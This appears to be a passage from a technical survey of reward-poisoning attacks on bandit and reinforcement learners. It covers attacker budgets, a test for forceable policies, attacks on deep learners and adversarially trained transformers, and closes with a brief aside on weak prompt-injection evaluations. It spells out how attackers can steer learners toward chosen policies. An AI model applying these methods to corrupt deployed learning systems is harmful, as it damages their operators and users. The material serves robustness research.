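The attacker wants the learner to always stay where it is. A learner that starts in room A and stays for both steps earns 0.5. The attacker can cut the reward for moving to room B from 1 to 0, but the reward of 0.6 for staying in room B remains because staying is a target action. Moving and then staying therefore earns 0.6, still 0.1 more than staying in room A. A larger budget would not help, because the attacker has already removed all it can.

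This can't happen in a bandit, because a pull has no later consequences. An attacker who can reduce the other arms' rewards to 0 can force the learner to choose any arm with a mean reward above 0.

The rule about target actions matters as much as the range. If every episode began in room A, a learner that followed the target policy would never enter room B. The attacker could cut the reward for staying in room B to 0.2, so that moving there earned only 0.2 in total. It would rarely have to make this change. The attack is harder if some episodes begin in room B, because the attacker must then falsify the reward for staying there throughout the run.

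Without a lower limit on rewards, the attacker could simply report −0.2 for moving out of room A. Moving and then staying would then earn 0.4, less than the 0.5 for staying. Rangi and colleagues give a general version of this attack for an attacker who doesn't know the task and has to estimate the mean rewards as it goes. When the learner deviates from the target policy at step h, the attacker reports the lowest plausible mean reward of the target action, minus a small margin, minus

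(H − h) × (highest plausible mean reward − lowest plausible mean reward).

The last term cancels the most that the learner could gain over the remaining steps by deviating. It is often larger than necessary. With perfect estimates of the mean rewards, the attacker would report slightly less than −0.5 for moving out of room A, although any reward below −0.1 would be enough. In an episode of 1,000 steps, with mean rewards spread between 0 and 1, the false reward at the first step could be about −1,000.

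The attack still needs only a small total budget. If a learner's regret without an attack is of order √T, the budget is also of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, because the learner soon deviates only rarely from the target policy. But individual reward changes can be far too large to go unnoticed, as in Zuo's bandit tests.

An attacker who can also override actions can force any policy while keeping rewards between 0 and 1. Whenever the learner deviates from the target policy, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. A learner that tries to leave room A therefore stays there and sees a reward of 0 for trying, with only 0.25 to come. The reward changes and overridden actions in this attack also add up to order √T. Rangi and colleagues show that some learners can't be forced with less.

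### A test for whether a policy can be forced

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a test for whether an attacker with a total budget of o(T) can force a particular policy. It applies to linear Markov decision processes, which extend linear bandits to multiple states. The d features now describe a state and action together, and both the mean reward and the probabilities of the next state depend linearly on them. A task with a separate table entry for every state and action is a special case.

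Shared features can protect a learner from being forced into some policies. Suppose a travel site recommends a cheap, a mid-priced or an expensive hotel, and its learner assumes that rewards follow a straight line with price. If the line rises, the expensive hotel looks best, and if it falls, the cheap one does. No straight line puts the mid-priced hotel strictly ahead of both, so an attacker who poisons the rewards can't make the learner strictly prefer it.

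The test is a convex program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve efficiently. It searches, under three constraints, for false reward weights, one set for each step of an episode, that make the target policy best by the largest possible margin m.

- In every state that the target policy visits, the total expected reward of the target action must exceed that of any other action by at least m. The program calculates these totals from the false weights.
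- In those states, the false weights must give the target action its true reward. The attacker then pays nothing while the learner follows the target policy.
- The weights for each step, treated as a vector, must have a length of at most √d. The model places the same limit on the true weights, so this stops the attacker from inventing rewards of unlimited size.

If the largest possible m is positive, the attacker can force the policy by using the false weights to set the reward whenever the learner departs from the target policy. A learner with sublinear regret departs from it in only o(T) episodes. If the largest m is negative, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call the task intrinsically robust, and a successful attack needs a total budget that grows in proportion to T. If it is zero, the target policy can at best tie with another, which also counts as robust. They report that the largest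 m in the two-room example is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

They also replace the limit on the weights with a per-step cap b, and obtain a margin of 2(b − b₀)/(1 + γ), where b₀ is Zhang and colleagues' upper threshold. This margin is positive exactly when b exceeds b₀. But the attack on the row of squares succeeded with a cap of 0.11, which is below b₀, so the formula understates the best possible margin there.

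A task is intrinsically robust if even one learner with sublinear regret resists attack, because it counts as attackable only if an attack exists against every such learner. The proof uses LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm with no special defence against poisoning. Other learners might still be vulnerable in the same task. The result also concerns one target policy at a time, so an attacker who fails to force one policy may be able to force another that is nearly as harmful.

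The test requires full knowledge of the task. For attackers who lack this knowledge, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues propose a two-stage attack. For roughly the first √T episodes, the attacker steers the learner towards the target policy while estimating how the task works. It then penalises departures from that policy for the rest of the run. Under several assumptions about the learner and the data, the attack uses a total budget of order T^(3/4), again ignoring logarithmic factors. Failure to complete either stage does not prove that the task is robust, since a different attack might work.

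### Testing the prediction on control tasks

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks. In Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot learns to run, and the attacker wanted it to run backwards. In MountainCar, a car has to climb a hill, and the attacker wanted it to climb the opposite one. In Pendulum, the learner has to balance a pendulum upright, and the attacker wanted it held horizontally.

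None of these tasks is linear, so they used a method called CTRL to learn features that made each one approximately linear. This training involves chance, so repeated runs on the same task gave different features, some of which the test classed as vulnerable and others as robust. They collected 100 of these learned environments for each class and ran attacks for up to 20,000 episodes in each. They measured success by whether the attacker's cumulative changes levelled off and by whether the learner's policy approached the target.

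| Task | Predicted vulnerable: changes levelled off | Predicted vulnerable: learner reached target | Predicted robust: changes did not level off | Predicted robust: learner did not reach target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The predictions were right most of the time, even though the linear approximation is rough. Predictions of robustness were less reliable. In MountainCar, the learner reached the attacker's target in 12% of the environments that the test had classed as robust.

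Half-Cheetah appears in both the robust and the vulnerable class, depending on the learned features, so the results do not show that the task itself is either. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee might not hold for the original environment, though they describe the test as accurate there in their conclusion. Because they collected 100 environments per class, the results also do not show how often training produces robust features.

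The measures of success have weaknesses too. The theory concerns growth over an unlimited number of episodes, and a curve that is still rising after 20,000 episodes might level off later. The experiments compare policies by the distance between the weights of two neural networks, but networks with very different weights can behave alike. When an attack fails, a better one might still have worked.

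### Attacks on deep learners

Earlier work had shown that reward poisoning can ruin deep learners, which use neural networks instead of tables, but it offered no general test of which tasks were vulnerable. The attacks also used different limits, so their results are hard to compare.

*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) presents VA2C-P, an attack on learners that collect a batch of experience, update their policy and then collect another batch. The attacker may poison only a limited number of batches. There is also a limit on the length of the vector of changes in each batch, scaled for batch size, but no separate cap on each step. If the scaled limit is 1 and a batch has 1,000 steps, the attacker could change every reward by 1, or a single reward by about 32.

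For each batch, the attacker calculates the false rewards that would most damage the learner's next policy. It then estimates how far that policy would move and attacks only if the movement is among the largest seen so far. To do this, the attacker keeps its own estimate of how much true reward the learner's policy earns.

Sun and colleagues tested four learning algorithms on five tasks. VA2C-P generally reduced the learners' rewards more than an attack that chose its batches and changes at random, which sometimes helped the learner. VA2C-P also forced learners to adopt a policy chosen by the attacker in two tasks, although the policy in both was just to keep going right. A black-box version, which had to imitate the learner's policy instead of copying it, was effective but weaker. The attacker still has to know which learning algorithm the victim uses.

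Xu and colleagues assume a less informed attacker, which sees only the current state, action and reward, and knows neither the algorithm nor how the environment works. They limit the size of each change, the number of poisoned steps and the total change in each episode. Their action evasion attack picks a random action for each state and subtracts b from the reward whenever the learner takes that action or one close to it. The learner then avoids those actions, including some it needs. In a maze, for example, the attack might teach it to avoid the only turning that leads to the exit.

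The table below shows scores for Hopper, in which a one-legged robot learns to hop. Training lasted 600,000 steps, and the attacker could change the reward by at most 25 at each step and 2,500 in total in each episode. Each score is for the best policy found during training, averaged over ten runs. Without an attack, the two learning algorithms, TD3 and SAC, scored 3,502 and 3,496.

| Maximum poisoned fraction ε | TD3, action evasion | TD3, random steps | SAC, action evasion | SAC, random steps |
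|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,443 | 3,580 | 3,463 | 3,468 |
| 0.5% | 2,845 | 3,524 | 3,335 | 3,414 |
| 1% | 159 | 3,482 | 2,220 | 3,355 |
| 2% | 23 | 3,021 | 55 | 3,492 |

As in bandits, which steps the attacker poisons matters far more than how many. Changing the reward by 25 on 1% of steps uses a total budget of at most 150,000, or an average of 0.25 per training step, while a good policy earns about 4 per step. These changes did almost no harm when spread over random steps, but they stopped TD3 from learning to hop when concentrated on particular actions.

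The attacks did not work everywhere. One of the learners, dueling DQN, withstood them in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task. Another version of the attack, which penalises every action except a randomly chosen one in each state, did less damage to both learners in Hopper at 2% than at 1%. The cap on each change, b, was also large. Across the eight tasks, it was about three to seven times the range of average reward per step, and Xu and colleagues found that small values of b had little effect. An attacker could use smaller changes by also raising the rewards of the actions it wants, but it would then have to poison far more steps.

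In a test on a swimming robot under Sun and colleagues' limits, action evasion did more damage than the black-box version of VA2C-P. The learner's average reward per episode was 30.07 without an attack, 25.49 under black-box VA2C-P and 14.75 under action evasion. Action evasion took about 2 minutes to compute, compared with nearly 2 hours for VA2C-P. The test covered only one task and one learning algorithm, but it suggests that an attacker can do serious damage without modelling the learner.

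An attacker can also force a chosen policy on a deep learner without knowing its algorithm. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2023) subtract from the reward b times the distance between the learner's action and the target action, with the distance scaled to run from 0 to 1. They call this an adaptive target attack, but it is non-adaptive in the sense used here.

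Xu and Singh cap the total change to the rewards at C and the change per step at b, with no separate limit on the fraction of steps poisoned. If, with probability at least 1 − p, a learner's actions stay within an average distance z of the best ones for the rewards it receives, the expected total change is at most (z + p)bT. With z = 5%, p = 1%, b = 1 and a million steps, that is 60,000. If the learner keeps exploring at a constant rate, this bound grows in proportion to T, whereas the amount of poisoning in Rangi and colleagues' theorem grows as √T. In Xu and Singh's tests, which included MountainCar and Half-Cheetah, learners took actions close to the target ones.

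The choice of attack also affects how robust a learner appears. Xu and colleagues criticise an earlier test in which the attack on a robust deep learner simply reversed the sign of rewards. When they applied that attack to 1% of steps in Hopper, with no cap on the size of the changes, an ordinary TD3 learner still scored 3,157. Action evasion on the same share of steps reduced its score to 159.

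## How regret changes with the poisoned fraction and the budget in bandit tests

Researchers have mostly tested robust learners separately, against attacks of their own design, so the results are hard to compare. Sasnauskas and colleagues ran the same tests on several bandit learners, including a model they had trained against simulated attackers, while varying the poisoned fraction ε and the attack-vector norm B.

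### Learning from a record of pulls

The underlying model is the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most large language models. In the bandit setting, DPT takes a record of pulls and rewards as input and outputs a probability for each arm.

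1. Draw a bandit at random from a chosen distribution of tasks.
2. Generate a record of pulls and rewards from it, choosing each arm's share of the pulls at random too.
3. After each entry in the record, have the network give every arm a probability of being the best.
4. Adjust the network's weights to raise the probability of the arm that really is best.
5. Repeat with many other bandits.

The training penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the best arm. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6, so the network does badly if it puts most of its probability on one arm before the record justifies it.

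After training, the weights stay fixed. On a new bandit, the context starts empty and the network gives every arm about the same probability. The learner draws an arm from these probabilities, adds the pull and its reward to the context, and runs the network again. As the context grows, the probabilities concentrate on one arm. The learner therefore explores at first and explores less later, although nobody trained it to explore. Lee and colleagues found that it explored about as well as hand-designed algorithms.

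They also prove that, under some conditions, DPT is equivalent to posterior sampling, the general method that includes Thompson sampling. The designer of a Thompson sampler specifies its starting assumptions about rewards, whereas DPT learns them from the bandits in its training data. Those bandits gave only genuine rewards, so this training does not prepare DPT for false ones.

### Training against attackers

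Sasnauskas and colleagues call their version AT-DPT, for "adversarially trained". They take a trained DPT, draw 200 bandits and give each one its own attacker. Each attacker has a vector v of five shifts, one for each arm. At each step, with probability ε, it adds the shift for the arm just pulled to the reward. It ignores earlier pulls, so it is non-adaptive. It would do the same damage in the corruption model, because it could commit to the same five shifts before every round.

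The attacker tries to minimise

expected total true reward + 10 × max(0, ‖v‖ − B),

where ‖v‖ is the length of the vector, √(v₁² + … + v₅²). A similar penalty limits how much the attacker can randomise its shifts. The attack is untargeted, because the formula rewards any loss of true reward, whichever arm causes it. The cap B is soft. Exceeding it by 1 costs the attacker 10 units, which is worth paying if the longer vector takes more than 10 units of true reward from the learner.

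Each round of training has three parts.

1. The learner plays every bandit for 500 steps while that bandit's attacker poisons its rewards.
2. The attackers adjust their shifts, using the true rewards.
3. The learner trains on the poisoned records, with the arm that is truly best as the correct answer.

Over 20 rounds, the learner's regret rises sharply as the attackers improve, then falls as the learner adapts. The network is small, with four layers. This stage takes about 25 minutes on one data-centre processor, after more than three hours of ordinary DPT training.

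The third part needs an oracle, a source that gives the best arm in every training task. This is easy in a simulation because the experimenter chose each arm's mean reward. Training AT-DPT for a real recommender would require many earlier tasks whose best option is already known, though the learner does not need the oracle after training. Lee and colleagues suggest running another learning algorithm on each task and using its final choice as the answer. Sasnauskas and colleagues warn that this may not be possible with an attacker present, and suggest using recorded data with simulated attacks instead.

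### The test bandits and what their regret means

The tests follow a design by Lee and colleagues. Each bandit has five arms, with true means drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, and each run lasts 500 steps. Sasnauskas and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times. They tested AT-DPT against attackers trained on a different copy of it, so it didn't face the attacks it had trained on.

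A regret of 50 can be compared with the regret of random play. The best of the five arms has a mean of 5/6 on average, because all five means fall below a value x with probability x⁵. A learner that picks arms at random earns an average of 1/2 per step, so it loses 1/3 per step, or about 167 over the run.

The other means average 4/6, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. Always pulling the second-best arm gives a regret of about 83, and always pulling the worst gives about 333.

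### Raising the poisoned fraction

The table shows average regret with B = 3. Each learner faces non-adaptive attackers trained against that kind of learner. Trimmed-mean UCB is a tuned version of Niss and Tewari's crUCB.

| Learner | Clean | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 8.9 | 28.4 | 51.1 | 94.3 |
| Trimmed-mean UCB | 9.2 to 15.8 | 18.4 | 33.5 | 82.5 |
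| DPT | 12.1 | 22.7 | 33.2 | 59.4 |
| AT-DPT | 12.4 to 14.5 | 14.5 | 17.9 | 24.2 |

Trimmed-mean UCB and AT-DPT each have a range of clean results because their settings depend on the poisoned fraction, ε. Trimmed-mean UCB takes the expected ε as an input, and a separate AT-DPT model is trained for each ε. Thompson sampling and DPT are not given ε. All 95% margins of error are about 5 or less.

Thompson sampling has the lowest regret of the four algorithms without poisoning, but the highest at every poisoned fraction. AT-DPT's regret is a few points higher than Thompson sampling's without poisoning, but about a quarter as large at ε = 0.4. Trimmed-mean UCB has lower regret than DPT at ε = 0.1, the two are level at 0.2, and DPT has much lower regret at 0.4.

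Trimming becomes less useful at high poisoned fractions because it removes rewards from both ends, while the false ones lie at only one. Suppose the attacker makes 40% of the best arm's rewards very low. The learner cuts the lowest 40%, which are false, and the highest 40%, which are genuine. This leaves the lowest third of the genuine rewards, whose average is about 0.33 below the arm's true mean. The best arm leads the second-best by only 0.17 on average, so this error is often large enough to stop the learner from identifying it. The same calculation gives an error of 0.13 at ε = 0.2 and 0.06 at ε = 0.1.

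Guarantees that add the total budget C to the regret are of little use here, as they are whenever the poisoned fraction is constant. C can average as much as εBT, which is 150 at ε = 0.1 and 600 at ε = 0.4, while random play has a regret of only 167.

At ε = 0.4, Thompson sampling loses slightly more than it would by always pulling the second-best arm. An attack that hid the best arm and did little else would cause about this much loss. More damaging attacks exist within the same limits. For example, in a bandit whose means are exactly 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6, an attacker could add 2 to the worst arm's reward, subtract 1.4 from the best arm's and subtract 0.6 from the second-best arm's at 40% of pulls. This vector of changes has a length of 2.5, which is within the cap. The worst arm's observed mean rises to 0.97, and no other arm's exceeds 0.5.

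A learner that relies on averages would drift towards the worst arm, and its regret could come much closer to 333 than to 94. The table therefore shows regret under the attacks that training found, which may not be the worst possible. When Sasnauskas and colleagues trained the non-adaptive attackers for 400 rounds instead of 20, Thompson sampling's regret barely changed, at 27.4, 51.8 and 94.3 for the three fractions.

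AT-DPT's figure of 24.2 also depends on each attacker having only five fixed shifts. If the false rewards can take any form, Agrawal and colleagues' formula gives a smallest detectable gap of 0.58 for this noise and ε = 0.4. The best arm leads by at least that much in only about one in 75 of these bandits.

AT-DPT does worse when its oracle makes errors, but it can still have lower regret than Thompson sampling. Sasnauskas and colleagues list versions marked as 10%, 20% and 30% suboptimal, apparently for the share of training answers that named a worse arm. At ε = 0.2, facing attackers trained against Thompson sampling, these versions had regret of 25.9, 31.2 and 36.8, compared with 19.0 for the ordinary AT-DPT and 51.1 for Thompson sampling.

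### Similar average shifts, different results

Two of the tests have similar average shifts, calculated as ε times the size of each change. A plain average is affected only by this shift. With frequent, small changes (ε = 0.4 and B = 1), the vector of average shifts can have a length of 0.4. With rare, large changes (ε = 0.1 and B = 3), it can have a length of 0.3.

| Learner | ε = 0.4, B = 1 | ε = 0.1, B = 3 |
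|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 30.1 | 28.4 |
| Ordinary UCB | 36.6 | 27.3 |
| Trimmed-mean UCB | 34.6 | 18.4 |
| DPT | 31.6 | 22.7 |
| AT-DPT | 29.3 | 14.5 |

AT-DPT has practically no advantage over Thompson sampling when the attacker makes frequent small changes to rewards, but its regret is half that of Thompson sampling when the changes are rare and large. Trimmed-mean UCB does worse than Thompson sampling in the first case and much better in the second.

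Some of this improvement comes from the average shift being a quarter smaller in the second test, rather than from better resistance to false rewards. Ordinary UCB serves as a control because it does not filter rewards. Its regret without an attack is 16, so the attacks added about 21 in the first test and 11 in the second. For trimmed-mean UCB, they added 19 and 9, nearly the same reduction. The rest of its improvement comes from its lower clean regret at ε = 0.1, where it discards a fifth of its data instead of four-fifths. The table is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that trimming copes especially well with rare large changes.

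For AT-DPT, the added regret fell from about 15 to 2, far more than the smaller average shift can explain. With ε held at 0.4, raising B from 1 to 3 tripled the average shift available to the attacker. Regret rose from 30.1 to 94.3 for Thompson sampling, from 34.6 to 82.5 for trimmed-mean UCB and from 31.6 to 59.4 for DPT, but fell from 29.3 to 24.2 for AT-DPT. A separate AT-DPT was trained for each cap, so these figures show how well AT-DPT can be trained against each kind of attack, not how one fixed learner responds to both.

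The most likely explanation is that larger shifts make false rewards easier to recognise. This is an inference from the tables of Sasnauskas and colleagues, who did not test it directly. If an attacker spreads its vector evenly, each shift is 0.45 when B = 1 and 1.34 when B = 3, or 1.5 and 4.5 times the standard deviation of the noise. For an arm with a mean of 0.5, a shift of −0.45 moves the false rewards to around 0.05, where they mix with genuine ones, so a single reward of 0.2 could be either. A shift of −1.34 moves them to around −0.84, where genuine rewards almost never fall.

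Because the attacker uses the same shift every time, an arm's rewards form two clusters. If the poisoned fraction is below one half, the larger cluster will usually be the genuine one once the learner has pulled the arm often enough. The learner can then ignore the smaller cluster and lose little except the wasted pulls, unless the clusters overlap, in which case it can't separate them however well it has trained.

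Thompson sampling gains least when the attack changes to rare large shifts, even though the average shift is smaller, plausibly because such shifts make averages more erratic. Shifting 40% of an arm's rewards by 1 raises their standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.57, while shifting 10% of them by 3 raises it to 0.95. A learner tuned for much less noise than this will give too much weight to a few misleading rewards.

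Neither ε nor B, nor their product, puts the learners in a fixed order. At ε = 0.4, their regret is nearly equal under one cap and differs by a factor of four under another. The values of B are also approximate. Between B = 1 and B = 3, each extra unit of length added about 32 to Thompson sampling's regret, while the penalty for exceeding the cap was only 10 per unit. As the objective is written, attackers at B = 1 had reason to exceed the cap. The large difference in regret between the two settings shows that the penalty restrained them, but perhaps not completely.

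### Linear bandits

Sasnauskas and colleagues also tested linear bandits, with ten arms and two features per arm. The features were the same in every task, and only the two weights that turn them into rewards changed. DPT never received the features directly, but it could learn their effect in training, which left only two unknown numbers to estimate in each new task.

The comparison learners were LinUCB and CRLinUCB, a robust version of LinUCB from *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* by Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack (2022). CRLinUCB enlarges the exploration bonus by a term proportional to C, much as robust elimination widens its error margins. When C is known, Ding and colleagues prove a regret bound of order dC√T, where d is the number of features. This bound is weaker than the later one by He, Zhou and colleagues. When C is unknown, a second algorithm tries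 a range of possible budgets during the run and favours those that yield more reward.

The average regrets below are for B = 3, with each learner again facing attackers trained against it. The CRLinUCB figures are for a tuned version.

| Learner | Clean | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 3.5 | 7.6 | 18.8 | 35.2 |
| CRLinUCB | 2.9 | 7.8 | 16.0 | 35.4 |
| DPT | 3.4 | 14.4 | 35.5 | 71.4 |
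| AT-DPT | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The larger bonus gave CRLinUCB almost no protection. DPT, which did better than Thompson sampling under attack in the ordinary bandits, is the worst learner here at every poisoned fraction. Perhaps a model that has learned to solve a task from a few rewards is easily misled when some of them are false. Lee and colleagues found that DPT could match an efficient linear algorithm on clean rewards, and the clean column is consistent with that.

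AT-DPT has lower regret under attack than without one, and at ε = 0.2 the difference is larger than the margins of error. False rewards should help a learner only if they carry information, and these may. An attacker trying to hide the best arm will lower that arm's rewards, so an unusually low reward is a hint that the arm is good. AT-DPT was trained against such attackers and could have learned to use this hint. Randomly chosen shifts carry no information about which arm is best, and AT-DPT's results under them fit this explanation. Its regret was between 4.6 and 5.3, even though random shifts did much less harm than learned ones to the other three learners.

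### How much AT-DPT knows beforehand

AT-DPT has an advantage over the standard algorithms because its test bandits come from the same distribution as its training bandits. Suppose an arm returns a reward of 2.5. A learner that knows nothing about the range of the means would take this as strong evidence that the arm is good. But AT-DPT was trained on thousands of records in which no mean exceeded 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3. A genuine reward of 2.5 would be at least five standard deviations above its mean, so this one is almost certainly poisoned.

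The ordinary DPT has the same knowledge of the tasks as AT-DPT but never trained with an attacker, so it gives a rough idea of how much that knowledge and the adversarial training each contribute. At ε = 0.4 in the five-armed bandits, Thompson sampling had a regret of 94.3, DPT 59.4 and AT-DPT 24.2. DPT therefore achieved about half of AT-DPT's improvement over Thompson sampling without any adversarial training. This split is crude because DPT also differs from Thompson sampling in other ways, and in the linear bandits DPT's knowledge of the tasks did not protect it at all.

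Another test suggests that experience of similar tasks helps. Sasnauskas and colleagues trained transformers by Algorithm Distillation, a method that teaches a network to imitate the learning histories of an existing algorithm. At ε = 0.4, a network that had imitated trimmed-mean UCB did better than trimmed-mean UCB itself but worse than AT-DPT.

Sasnauskas and colleagues see this use of prior knowledge as the purpose of the method, and it does benefit someone who faces many similar tasks. They argue that if training reached an equilibrium, where neither the learner nor the attackers could improve, AT-DPT would in effect perform posterior sampling with a correction for the attack. They have not proved that training reaches this equilibrium, so AT-DPT has no guarantee like those for crUCB or robust elimination, which hold for every bandit that meets their conditions, even one unlike earlier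 bandits.

Lee and colleagues found that DPT worked well at noise levels not used in training, but their tests included no attacker. Adversarial training might make unfamiliar tasks harder. If a new bandit had an arm with a true mean of 3, that arm's genuine rewards would look just like the false ones AT-DPT has learned to ignore.

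## How the choice of attacker changes the results of bandit tests

AT-DPT's low regret under attack could mean that it is a strong defence, or that its attackers were weak. Researchers have met this problem many times with image classifiers, where an attacker makes small changes to a picture so that a neural network mislabels it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Almost all of the original papers had included attacks designed for the defence, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen with simpler attacks. They concluded that such tests cannot be automated, because each attack has to be built around the way the defence works.

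Weaker tests are still common. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that many academic studies of prompt injection use attacks that are not adapted to the defence. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads.

Researchers in this field call an attack built for a particular defence "adaptive". For bandits, an adaptive attacker is one that reacts to the learner's past behaviour, so "tailored" is a safer word. A tailored attack need not be adaptive in the bandit sense, since it can consist of five fixed shifts.

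Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a checklist for spotting tests whose attacks are too weak. Four of its warning signs apply directly to bandits:

- Random attacks do more harm than tailored ones.
- A larger budget does less harm than a smaller one.
- The attack gets stronger if its search runs for twice as long.
- The defence has faced only the kind of attack it trained on.

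The table below shows average regret at ε = 0.4 and B = 3, with 95% margins of error. Sasnauskas and colleagues trained every attacker except the random one for 400 rounds. AT-DPT has two versions, one trained against each kind of attacker.

| Learner | Random shifts | Non-adaptive, trained on Thompson sampling | Non-adaptive, trained on AT-DPT | Adaptive, trained on Thompson sampling | Adaptive, trained on AT-DPT |
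|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 34.1 ± 2.5 | 94.3 ± 4.8 | 106.3 ± 5.5 | 104.2 ± 26.7 | 90.2 ± 21.9 |
| Trimmed-mean UCB | 32.0 ± 1.7 | 79.9 ± 4.7 | 88.4 ± 4.4 | 79.6 ± 29.4 | 85.1 ± 23.5 |
| DPT | 37.3 ± 3.5 | 61.6 ± 6.6 | 61.6 ± 8.0 | 82.1 ± 20.7 | 97.9 ± 18.6 |
| AT-DPT (non-adaptive training) | 39.7 ± 3.8 | 29.8 ± 2.2 | 22.8 ± 1.6 | 81.0 ± 11.2 | 88.1 ± 20.0 |
| AT-DPT (adaptive training) | 41.4 ± 7.3 | 42.6 ± 6.7 | 38.0 ± 6.4 | 36.4 ± 9.4 | 37.1 ± 6.6 |

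### Random attackers

The random attacker draws its five shifts once, before the test starts, and clips them to the cap B. Against this attacker, Thompson sampling and trimmed-mean UCB both have lower regret than AT-DPT, so this test alone would suggest that adversarial training doesn't help. Against non-adaptive attackers trained on Thompson sampling, the order reverses, and AT-DPT's regret is less than a third of Thompson sampling's.

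The AT-DPT row also gives the first sign that trained attackers can understate the worst case. Non-adaptive attackers trained against AT-DPT raise its regret to 22.8, while random shifts raise it to 39.7. A trained attacker could have chosen any of those random shifts, so the worst-case regret for AT-DPT under these limits is at least 39.7. It is probably well above that, because 39.7 is an average over many random draws.

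The training procedure may explain why the trained attackers did so badly. They trained against a copy of AT-DPT that was also training against them, so the learner had a chance to correct each weakness they found. A tailored test would freeze AT-DPT's weights and train new attackers against it until they stopped improving.

AT-DPT may also have learned to treat a suspiciously low reward as evidence that an arm is good, as it seemed to in the linear bandits. If so, random shifts would sometimes mislead it by lowering a bad arm's rewards.

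Even the "random" attacker is not standardized. An earlier version of the paper, *Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning Recover From Reward Poisoning Attacks?* (2025), used the same ε and B but reported regrets of 19.1 for Thompson sampling and 45.4 for AT-DPT under the random attacker. The clean results hardly changed between the versions, so the random shifts were probably different.

Random attackers are not much use for training either. At ε = 0.2, an AT-DPT trained on random shifts had a regret of 24.8 against attackers trained on Thompson sampling, compared with 19.0 for the ordinary AT-DPT and about 35 for DPT. Even against random shifts it had no advantage, with a regret of 21.0 compared with 20.4 for the ordinary AT-DPT.

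### Attackers trained on a different learner

An attack designed for one learner may also work on another, and it can do more harm than a tailored attack, though it should usually do less. Non-adaptive attackers trained against AT-DPT raised Thompson sampling's regret to 106.3, while those trained against Thompson sampling raised it to 94.3. The difference is too large for the margins of error to explain.

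The attackers trained against Thompson sampling had therefore missed a better attack. Longer training would not have revealed this. Their results were the same after 400 rounds as after 20, so they passed the check on search time. They had probably settled on making the best arm look bad, which is enough for a regret of about 83, and small adjustments could not improve on that. To do much more damage, an attacker has to make a bad arm look good, but it learns little about the effect of raising an arm's rewards if the learner seldom pulls that arm.

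Transferred attacks can also be very weak. The original version of crUCB, the algorithm behind trimmed-mean UCB, performed so badly in these tests that attackers learned little from it. At ε = 0.1, attackers trained on it raised Thompson sampling's regret to only 22.4, while those trained on Thompson sampling itself raised it to 28.4. Low regret under a transferred attack is therefore only weak evidence of robustness, though high regret is still good evidence of a vulnerability.

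### Adaptive attackers

The adaptive attackers are transformers with the same architecture as the learner, but without pretraining. They see which arms the learner has pulled and the true rewards, and they can change their shifts during the run.

With 10% of steps poisoned (ε = 0.1), Thompson sampling had a regret of 91.0 ± 29.3 against an adaptive attacker trained on it, and 27.4 ± 1.6 against a non-adaptive one. The non-adaptive attacker had to poison 40% of steps to do similar damage. The adaptive attacker's wide margin makes that match unreliable, but even the lower end of its range, about 62, is more than twice the non-adaptive figure at ε = 0.1. Poisoning more steps added little to the regret the adaptive attacker caused, which was 91.6 at ε = 0.2 and 104.2 at ε = 0.4, again with margins of around 30.

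Timing could explain some of this. Changing an arm's second reward moves its average by half the size of the change, while changing its hundredth reward moves the average by a hundredth. An adaptive attacker can make large changes early and different ones once the learner has formed a preference, although chance still decides which steps it can poison.

But the budget may also be looser for adaptive attackers. B caps the length of a non-adaptive attacker's vector of five shifts, but an adaptive attacker has no single vector because its shifts depend on what has happened so far. The penalty in Sasnauskas and colleagues' objective uses each arm's mean false reward, and they do not explain how to calculate that mean when the shifts depend on history.

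If the mean covers the whole run, an attacker could subtract 4 from an arm's early rewards and add 4 to the same number of later ones. The mean shift would be zero, so the penalty on the mean would not apply. A second penalty limits the variance of the false rewards, but whether it would apply here depends on the same missing definition. If the cap instead applies separately at each step, the attacker could shift the reward of whichever arm the learner has just pulled by the full 3. Doing this to all five arms would match a fixed vector of length 6.7. Under either reading, B = 3 lets an adaptive attacker change the rewards more than a non-adaptive one can.

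The non-adaptive attackers at ε = 0.1 also seem to have been much weaker than they could have been. In the earlier example bandit, with means from 1/6 to 5/6, an attacker could subtract 2 from the best arm's reward and add 2 to the second-best arm's at 10% of pulls, using a vector of length 2.8. The two arms' observed means would then be 0.63 and 0.87. A learner that relies on averages would soon favour the second-best arm, and its regret over 500 steps would be much closer to 83 than to 27. The rise from 27 to 91 therefore probably overstates what an attacker gains by adapting.

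### What training on adaptive attackers buys

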